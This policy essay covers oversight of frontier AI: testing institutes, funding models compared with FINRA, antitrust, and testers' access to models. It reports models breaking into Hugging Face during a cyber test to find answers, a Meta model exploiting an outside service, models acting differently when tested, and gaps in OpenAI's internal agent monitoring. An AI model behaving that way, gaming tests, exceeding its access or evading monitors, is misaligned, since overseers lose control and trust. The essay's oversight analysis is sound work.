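In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, Altman, Brockman and the company proposed limiting how far AI gets ahead of people's abilities, with the limit changing over time. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this had hurt its competitive position. If rivals followed the same thresholds,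 a company that paused would fall less far behind.

OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 at every step, its perplexity is 8, and a better model that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. A developer can measure perplexity during training, long before anyone tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. But you can't tell from a lower score which abilities the model has gained, and two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way.

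The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on OpenAI's post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because other developers could negotiate over even an unfinished rule. But someone other than the developer has to set the threshold and judge whether the developer has passed, and a strengthened CAISI would be an obvious candidate.

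### Britain starts with best practice

The UK AI Security Institute's own plan is more modest. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, the institute says it will contribute by working with developers and others on the practices they most urgently need. The results could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

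The plan responds to risks that now appear during development, before a model is ready for release. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) likewise describes it as addressing gaps during training and evaluation. Best practice is a sensible place to start because developers can try it before anyone agrees on a final rule. A developer could test a new way of monitoring its agents and report that it slows them down or misses certain attacks. The institute could then revise its advice, and a standards committee could take up the method once it had settled. Roberts and Ziosi similarly advise against leaving fast-changing technical detail to ISO.

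The international network is doing similar work. It presented its first best-practice guidance in July at a meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for private evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable.

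Comparability is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, should expect

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. Both results are correct, but a minister who saw only the two percentages would think one institute had found a far more dangerous model. Until the institutes agree on such details, it makes little sense for one country to accept another's results.

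### Three ways to bring institutes into standard-setting

Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) argues that the institutes suit standards work because they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body, and can bring a country's developers and researchers together. The paper compares three models for which countries the institutes should work with.

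In the first model, the institutes of the Seoul Declaration's signatories would work together. Ten countries and the EU signed that declaration on AI safety at a summit in May 2024. They already cooperated on many other matters, so they could probably agree faster than a larger group, but China was not among them. The second model would bring together China, the United States and perhaps other signatories. It would cover nearly all frontier development, but neither side would want to reveal much about its own AI models. The third is globally inclusive, which would give the standards more legitimacy but make them slower to write. According to Fort, the institutes could take part in all three at once and keep the results consistent.

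The first model has made the most progress. The network that began two months after Fort's paper has nearly the same members as the declaration, plus Kenya, although Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. Its July guidance is an early step towards common standards.

Progress with China has come through finance ministries instead. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue in which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Curi describes this as a plan for notification, which is easier to agree on than a test. Institutes could still help by defining which incidents count, as OpenAI proposed the same week.

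The inclusive model has advanced least. The joint ISO and IEC committee has a wide membership but still lists no testing institute as a partner. OpenAI's September list adds India to the countries in the network but leaves out the EU AI Office, the only member with legal power to investigate a developer.

### What the institutes would need

The table puts the six questions to OpenAI's two most detailed plans for the institutes.

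| Question | Stronger CAISI (June) | Linked institutes (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it a mandate? | Congress | National governments, with CAISI coordinating |
| Who pays? | US taxpayers | Presumably each government pays for its own institute |
| Which models do testers see, and when? | The most capable models before public release; periodic assessments of internal use | Frontier models above set benchmark scores; no new right of access |
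| What does it publish? | The developer publishes CAISI's findings and its own response | Technical standards, including common rules for reporting incidents |
| What follows a failed test? | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides | Nothing, unless national law adds a penalty |
| Which countries does it cover? | The United States; federal agencies would also refuse unevaluated frontier models | Countries that choose to adopt the standards |

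Either plan would first require governments to give the institutes a secure legal basis. Congress could write CAISI's mission into law and require it to publish its methods and at least a summary of its results. A president could still dismiss CAISI's director, but the institute would break the law if it suddenly stopped publishing.

Guaranteeing access would also require legislation. A useful law would specify how long testers get with a model and whether they can examine a version without its safeguards. Britain could make testing by UK AISI a condition of selling a frontier model there. If the US government then told an American company to withhold the model from UK AISI, the company would have to disobey one government or delay its British launch. Britain would therefore also need a promise from the US government not to block access.

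The institutes would need steadier budgets to keep their staff. Khan reads a draft House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. The main difficulties are hiring experts and building classified computing facilities, since testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. Because many of those experts would come from the developers, Khan recommends rules to keep new employees away from decisions about their former companies, and a waiting period before staff can return to industry.

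The network also lacks a secretariat, so it depends on Britain's attention and budget. A few permanent employees could maintain shared tests, arrange for one institute to repeat another's work and record members' disagreements. Creating a secretariat would not require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board has one, and it was set up without a treaty.

Once members agree on testing methods, they could adopt mutual recognition. If CAISI tested a model by the agreed method, South Korea could accept the result and have its own testers focus on how well the safeguards work in Korean. Governments already do something similar for electrical goods under the IECEE scheme. Members would have to trust one another's independence as well as their methods, and CAISI's growing closeness to the White House will make that harder.

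### Can an adviser supervise?

UK AISI needs developers to keep sending it unreleased models, so it has a reason not to offend them. If it published a highly critical report just before a launch, the developer might decline to submit its next model. Even without such a threat, testers who rely on a company's engineers for access and advice may start to see problems as the company does. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal experts are better suited to technical reviews than the states, partly because they can "work closely with our teams". A supervisor should probably be careful about how closely it works with the companies it oversees.

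Supporters of the institutes reply that the testing works because of this close relationship. Engineers will tell an adviser about a weakness they would hide from an inspector who could ban their product. The fixes to ChatGPT Agent and to Anthropic's safeguards are decent evidence for this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think UK AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That would be difficult if it also fined American companies.

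OpenAI's blueprint also replies that compulsory evaluation would end CAISI's dependence on developers' goodwill for access. A developer could no longer punish CAISI by withholding a model, and would have to ignore any warning in public. That would improve on the current system. A bank choosing between two models might well avoid one that CAISI had advised against releasing.

The weak point is the deadline, after which a developer could release its model even if CAISI had not tested it. Suppose the law allowed CAISI 30 days per evaluation, and three developers submitted models in the same week when it had staff for only one. The other two models could go on sale untested. Khan observes that the system would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. For the worst risks, Khan doubts that publicity and later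 lawsuits are enough, because neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also questions relying on private assessors whom the developers would pay. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do that work directly and more independently.

Denying CAISI a veto also would not necessarily stop the government from blocking releases. In June the government held up two companies' models even though testing was officially voluntary, and Ball's *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, called the result licensing in practice. If officials are going to block releases anyway, developers would be better off with a published standard and a right of appeal.

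The reply is most convincing where a separate authority can act on what the testers find. The CPSC could recall a hair dryer without UL needing enforcement powers, and AI testers can likewise stay on good terms with a developer while another body enforces the rules. In the EU, a serious finding by an institute could prompt the Commission to open its own evaluation and, if necessary, restrict the model. Britain has no comparable regulator for frontier models, and the US Commerce Department would have to fall back on export controls.

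## Who pays for the body and who controls it

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, spent $1.7 billion in 2025, counting its subsidiaries. That is about 170 times CAISI's annual budget, and FINRA's regulation costs taxpayers nothing, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). A frontier AI body with a tenth of that money could hire good testers and rent the computing power they need. But FINRA's funding comes from the firms it regulates, and an AI body funded the same way would depend on money from the companies whose models it might have to fail.

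Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation at a conference in Amsterdam the same month, according to Stan. Their criticism is reasonable, but industry funds some regulators that work tolerably well and others that have failed badly. A lot depends on whether a company can leave the regulator and who can overrule the regulator's board.

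### How FINRA works

Any brokerage firm that deals with the American public must answer to FINRA. FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, with about 640,000 registered representatives. Fees on the firms' trading, income and staff make up most of its operating revenue. The rest comes from charges for particular services, such as qualification exams, and from contracts with other regulators. FINRA must file any new fee with its supervisor, the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

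FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, less than 5% of its operating revenue. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the operating budget assumes no income from fines, so the staff have no reason to fine firms to balance the books. Fine money goes into a separate account for purposes such as new technology and investor education. In the same year, FINRA's board gave members $150 million in rebates, about twice the amount of the fines.

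Under the by-law in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, public governors must outnumber industry governors. The board currently has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, so the public governors hold exactly half of the 22 seats and cannot pass anything on their own if everyone votes. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board itself appoints the other three and all the public governors. A public governor must have no "material business relationship" with a broker, but may have had one before. FINRA lists a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired Morgan Stanley executive among its public governors, alongside former SEC officials, and the board's chair works for a brokerage firm.

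The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and also inspects how FINRA does its job. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Securities Regulation* (2024) that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They covered subjects such as conflicts of interest and the openness of FINRA's governance.

FINRA can suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. In 2025 it expelled one firm, suspended four and barred 187 people. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 19 expulsions over the previous five years.

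### What critics and researchers make of its record

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms rehired many of them. This is a poor result for an industry that regulates itself through FINRA, though the study had no government-run system to compare it with. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) is more favorable, finding that FINRA concentrates its bars on cases of open dishonesty and harm to investors. Both findings can be true if FINRA removes the worst offenders and leaves the firms to deal with the rest.

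Critics say FINRA goes easy on the firms themselves. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. Kahn cites a consultancy, SLCG, that thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, though SLCG isn't neutral, because it sells advice to lawyers in securities cases. According to Rozen's *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, FINRA itself identified 35 firms with long lists of complaints and similar events when it proposed the rule in 2019. Some of those firms may have improved or closed since.

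FINRA's caseload is shrinking too. A law firm counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the previous year (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026), though FINRA points out that such counts leave out cases it settles informally. In June 2026 two outside experts hired by FINRA, one a former SEC commissioner, advised it to consider alternatives to formal enforcement (Eckert and Paredes, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, 2026). They say they relied on interviews and personal judgement, not data. So it is hard to know whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is becoming more lenient.

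The most damaging episode came in the 1990s, under FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers in many popular shares avoided the odd eighths. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. Academics found this pattern in price records. Stoltmann and Edwards write in *FINRA Governance Review* that the NASD had known the facts for a substantial time and done nothing. The NASD then agreed to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

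Stoltmann and Edwards doubt that this solved the problem. They found that public governors often arrived after long careers on Wall Street. In one case the NASD seated a man as an industry governor, then reclassified him as public while he worked for the same insurer. Their report comes from an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they have a stake in the argument, but a glance at the current board suggests they are at least partly right. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry, "composition drift", in which the interests of public members can shift over time until the board loses its focus on the public.

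### FINRA with five members

Congress could copy FINRA's by-laws, compulsory fees and federal approval of rules for an AI body, but FINRA's large membership would be harder to copy. Even if brokerage firms supplied all of FINRA's operating revenue, the average firm would account for about $520,000, or 0.03% of the total. Large firms pay much more, but FINRA can still displease almost any one of them without endangering its budget. If five developers split the cost of a $100 million AI body equally, each would provide $20 million. If one stopped paying, the body would have to find a fifth of its budget elsewhere or lay people off. A law could make the fees compulsory, but the developer could still lobby Congress to cut them.

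Expulsion would be very hard to use. When FINRA expels a firm, its customers can move to one of 3,000 others. Expelling OpenAI would cut off a product that huge numbers of people and businesses rely on, quite possibly including the government department that supervised the body. Everyone would know this, so the threat would do little to deter developers. The body would need smaller penalties it could actually impose, such as delaying one model, limiting who may use it, or fining a developer a percentage of its revenue. Fines on FINRA's scale would barely affect companies that spend billions of dollars on training.

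The board would also be difficult to set up. FINRA reserves industry seats for small, medium and large firms, whose interests often differ. With only five developers, each could have a seat, and all five would share an interest in cheap tests. The public seats would be hard to fill because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to do so. FINRA's rule against a material business relationship would not be enough. A public governor of an AI body should at least have sold any shares in developers and spent a few years away from them.

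FINRA can also learn about problems from investors, who sent it nearly 12,000 complaints in 2024, and by monitoring trading across the market. An AI body would have to find most problems by testing, because the public can't report dangers in a model that hasn't been released, such as good advice on growing a pathogen.

A small AI body would have one advantage in that it could keep a permanent team at each developer. FINRA, with far more members, carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, fewer than one for every three members.

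### Credit ratings and nuclear reactors

Nguyen and colleagues think credit rating agencies are the closest precedent for evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. An agency such as Moody's grades a bond according to how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy these grades, but since the 1970s the bond's issuer has usually paid for them. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

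The fees were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. A publicly funded agency might have made the same mistake. A change in the 1970s gives cleaner evidence of how payment affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the grades the two agencies gave the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's while investors paid it, and its grades rose to Moody's level once issuers did.

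Banks could also take their business to whichever rating agency was more generous. A single compulsory AI body would prevent this, since developers could not go elsewhere. The risk is greater under plans that use private auditors, including the White House accord and the companies' own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, if each developer may choose its auditor. The obvious fix is to have someone else choose the auditor. The US Senate voted for a version of this for credit ratings in 2010, but Congress eventually settled for a study, and issuers still choose their agency.

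The US nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and paid for it themselves. INPO inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers on loan from other plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes meetings at which chief executives saw one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums. The companies accepted this scrutiny because they feared that another accident anywhere might close every plant in the country.

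INPO still needed a regulator behind it. It complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The company running the plant made serious changes only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the reactors in 1987. Emergency shutdowns across the industry are much rarer than in the early 1980s, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone.

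Frontier developers also depend on one another's safety to some extent, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But most electric utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. Google would be much less willing to let staff from Anthropic, a competitor, examine its next model. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors, and it would need a regulator like the NRC to act when a developer ignored them.

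### Splitting the work three ways

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want AI developers to pay only for shared testing tools, where industry money would do the least harm. These tools, perhaps funded through the engineering consortium MLCommons, would make results from different evaluators comparable. Funders outside the industry would pay for all the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an organisation like RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

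For a test of whether a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, the independently funded group would decide how much help is too much. The developers would pay for the software that sends the questions to the model and records its answers. RAND or a similar organization would run the test and report the result.

Funding from a foundation or a few governments would work best for the specifications, because writing them is cheap. Thirty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year. The foundation would have to be chosen carefully. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its money would hardly count as neutral.

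Evaluation costs far more, and the plan is vague about who pays for it. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to sign agreements that commit them to several years of funding and access to their models, including those they use only internally. A developer that disliked a report in the first year would still owe money and access in the second and third. That is a good idea, but the evaluators would still receive industry money, and by the end of the third year they would be thinking about renewal.

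The shared tools are also not fully neutral, because their design affects what evaluators can detect. If the developers pay for a system that records a model's answers but not the steps it took to reach them, evaluators will struggle to use it to detect deception. The evaluators should therefore decide what the tools have to do, even if the developers pay for them and lend the engineers.

A compulsory levy would fix more of the problem. Each developer would pay an amount set by law, perhaps a share of its revenue, and a public body would pass the money to evaluators that the developer had not chosen. The NRC already gets nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress, not the industry, decides how much it may spend. A levy combined with separately funded specifications looks like the most robust of the options here, though it would take an act of Congress.

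### Public money can bend a body too

A body that depends on a government can lose its money or its independence for political reasons. In its 2026 budget request, the White House asked Congress to cut $325 million from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Congress can refuse, but it is hard to recruit experts to an institute that may shrink within a year. Britain funds its institute generously, but a future chancellor could reverse that in a single budget.

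CAISI's leadership changes show how politicians can direct a testing institute. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. A testing institute needs rules about former employers. But if officials apply them case by case, outsiders can't tell whether a decision reflects concern about conflicts of interest or a grudge against one company.

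Industry funding protects a body from some political pressure, but less than its supporters suggest. InvestmentNews reports the fall in FINRA's disciplinary cases alongside the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. If the two are connected, politics has affected a body that takes no money from taxpayers. That would not be very surprising, because the SEC supervises FINRA and the president appoints the SEC's members. An AI body under federal supervision would be open to the same pressure, even if industry funded it.

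A levy with a formula written into law would protect funding, because a hostile president or Congress would have to change the law to cut it, rather than quietly leave a line out of the annual budget. But it would not stop a president from appointing a weak supervisor.

### When competitors agree to be careful

On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They say the companies made the agreement largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for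 regulation.

The plaintiffs will have to show that praising a rival's essay amounts to an agreement, which is not obvious. But if there was a real agreement, the companies could not defend it simply by saying that it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger.

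Agreeing on a safety test usually carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a slowdown, because a common test can help customers compare products. In the 1980s, however, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from an antitrust claim in 1988. An AI body that wrote its tests to keep out open-source developers could face a similar case.

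Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse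 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Others think the law does get in the way. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, replies in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC had an opportunity to provide that guidance because they were already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

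Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about attacks or agreeing on how to run a test. It would offer weak protection for a slowdown, because it covers only what the government will prosecute and does not stop private citizens from suing, as the four subscribers did. An exemption would block such suits, but it would also remove one of the few checks on a group of very large companies that had agreed to hold back their products.

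Federal supervision may reduce the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. If Congress gave a federal agency similar power over an AI body's rules, the body's members might get similar protection. The companies' own Authority could not make that argument, because it would have no supervisor.

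## Access to unreleased models and the handling of secret findings

Secure funding and a fair-minded board would be of limited use to a body that saw only what developers chose to show it. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem for a FINRA-style regulator, but it applies equally to a government institute or a UN agency. Little information about an unreleased frontier model exists outside the company that built it, so an overseer depends on the developer for nearly everything it knows about the model.

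### What testers can learn at each level

Testers with the least access use the public product. If they ask it for help growing a pathogen and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards stopped that particular request. They still don't know whether the model could have given a good answer, so they can't say what would happen if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model. They have also started too late, because the public already has the product.

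Testers can find out what a model can do by using a version without safeguards, often called a helpful-only model. UK AISI wants access to this version, along with the version the developer plans to release and the ability to turn its safeguards on and off, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. If the helpful-only model gives competent advice on a pathogen, public safety depends on safeguards that people will start attacking on the day of release. Some developers also let testers read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which can help testers tell whether the model cannot do a task or is refusing or holding back.

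Researchers call all of this black-box access, because testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. It works poorly for rare behaviour. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in every 10,000 runs, testers who run it 1,000 times have a

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5%, chance of seeing it happen. A product with a million runs a day would produce about 100 such actions daily. Testers can do better if the developer also shows them the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that these figures allow more direct estimates than repeated sampling, though testers still need some idea of what to look for.

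Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples they choose, can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. If a little extra training makes a seemingly harmless model good at hacking, the model probably had most of the skill already, and someone who stole it could do the same training. With white-box access, testers can also examine the calculations inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they increasingly need to, because models can often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two. The evidence that white-box methods find more comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tested a closed model with full white-box access.

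Testers can learn things from internal documents and logs that they can't learn by questioning the model. Training records can show whether the developer filtered out dangerous material. The developer's own results can show whether a low score on an outside test reflects a weak model or a weak test. In practice, testers may get much less. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an evaluator can't check such an assurance without seeing those results.

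The deepest level of access covers models that a developer uses only internally. In a pilot from February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. An evaluator with this information can ask which systems an agent can reach and who would notice if it misbehaved, and the answers depend on the company as much as on the model.

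### How developers grant access now

In most cases, developers decide whether to grant access, and they grant it under a non-disclosure agreement for one release at a time. Time is often the tightest limit. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days, which would contain about 21 working days, roughly the EU minimum. In a week, testers can run the tools they already have and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design a new test or work out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because their software crashed.

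The EU code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model and information about it, but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three standard packages, from black-box testing with basic information to white-box testing with full internal reports. They think developers could already offer the middle one, which includes fine-tuning. Even if the packages were voluntary, they would let readers quickly judge how much weight to give a published test result.

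British MPs want firmer rights of access to models. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's framework. It also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree. The government had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

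### Dangers that come before release

A legal right to test models before release would not have addressed two of the summer's incidents, because both happened during evaluations. OpenAI's models were taking a cyber test when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by Irregular, a security company. A configuration error had given the model internet access. A rule that required more evaluations could increase this kind of risk unless it also covered how developers and testers contain the models.

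Internal use can also last much longer than a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their best models for safety-critical work and to automate parts of their own research. A company could run a model on its own systems for months before selling it, or never sell it. If that model helped build and test its successor but did the safety work badly, outside reviewers of the successor would start with unreliable evidence.

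Trump's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports help other companies avoid the same mistakes, but developers can only report incidents they notice, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its own.

### What outside reviewers found inside OpenAI

METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, have tried a more direct approach. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

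One employee from METR and one from Redwood carried out a similar review at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation, and the monitoring system's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their main questions were how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring.

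The reviewers found gaps on both points and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. They estimated that between 6% and 25% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was not eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. OpenAI also wrote in October that it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) runs for its most capable models.

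This is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find important problems. Nobody could have found these problems through the public product, or even with a helpful-only model. But two people did the review in three weeks, and they examined the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already changing it, so without a follow-up, nobody outside the company can say how well it works today.

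Investigators can also have deep access of one kind but lack another. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

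Supporters now want outside evaluators to carry out "embedded assessments", staying in the developer's offices with much the same access as employees who do similar safety work. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and Altman has promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuously assessing how developers monitor their internal agents, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout development. Unresolved problems would go to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in particularly serious cases to a government.

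Other industries already accept inspectors on site. US rules even require a nuclear plant to give federal inspectors free office space on request. Unlike a nuclear operator, Anthropic and OpenAI could send away inspectors they found inconvenient, subject to any contracts they sign, until a law forbids it.

### A body worth spying on

Every additional level of access gives spies more to steal. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with pre-release access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. FINRA's examiners also see a lot of confidential material, but none that would help a foreign military.

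The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers can fairly easily keep these off testers' computers by leaving them on company servers and having testers work through a restricted connection or at a company office. The testers' findings are harder to protect because they are small and easy to copy. A list of working jailbreaks might fit in an email, and the body would hold such lists for all the leading models. A corrupt tester with access to a helpful-only model could also use it to plan an attack.

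*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a resulting stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information they need to do good work. The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, recommends familiar precautions, such as giving each evaluator only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date. The security risks are real, although Google supported the project and developers have commercial reasons to emphasise them. Material could be stolen through an evaluator's laptop or a forgotten account rather than from the body's own network.

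Strict security makes it harder to hire evaluators, because background checks take time and many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a clearance. Working on-site reduces the risk of leaks slightly, since sensitive files can stay in the building. But an evaluator who visits Google and then Anthropic still carries knowledge from one competitor to the other, so the paper on embedded assessments suggests waiting periods before evaluators can change jobs.

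### Three tiers of disclosure

Nguyen and colleagues want the body to sort its findings into three tiers from its first day. The public would see unclassified ratings, each developer would get confidential findings about its own model, and only people with a security clearance would see classified details of dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a test showed that a model could find serious weaknesses in the software that controls water plants. The public would learn that the model had a high rating for cyberattacks. The developer would get transcripts of the test and a list of the safeguards that had failed. Cleared officials would learn which software had the weaknesses. The water companies would need the classified details most urgently, but most of their staff lack clearances, so the body would need a quick way to tell them enough to fix the weaknesses.

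Britain already does something similar without formal tiers. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would not publish its detailed results and methods, so that nobody could use them to manipulate its tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes findings being shared with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts.

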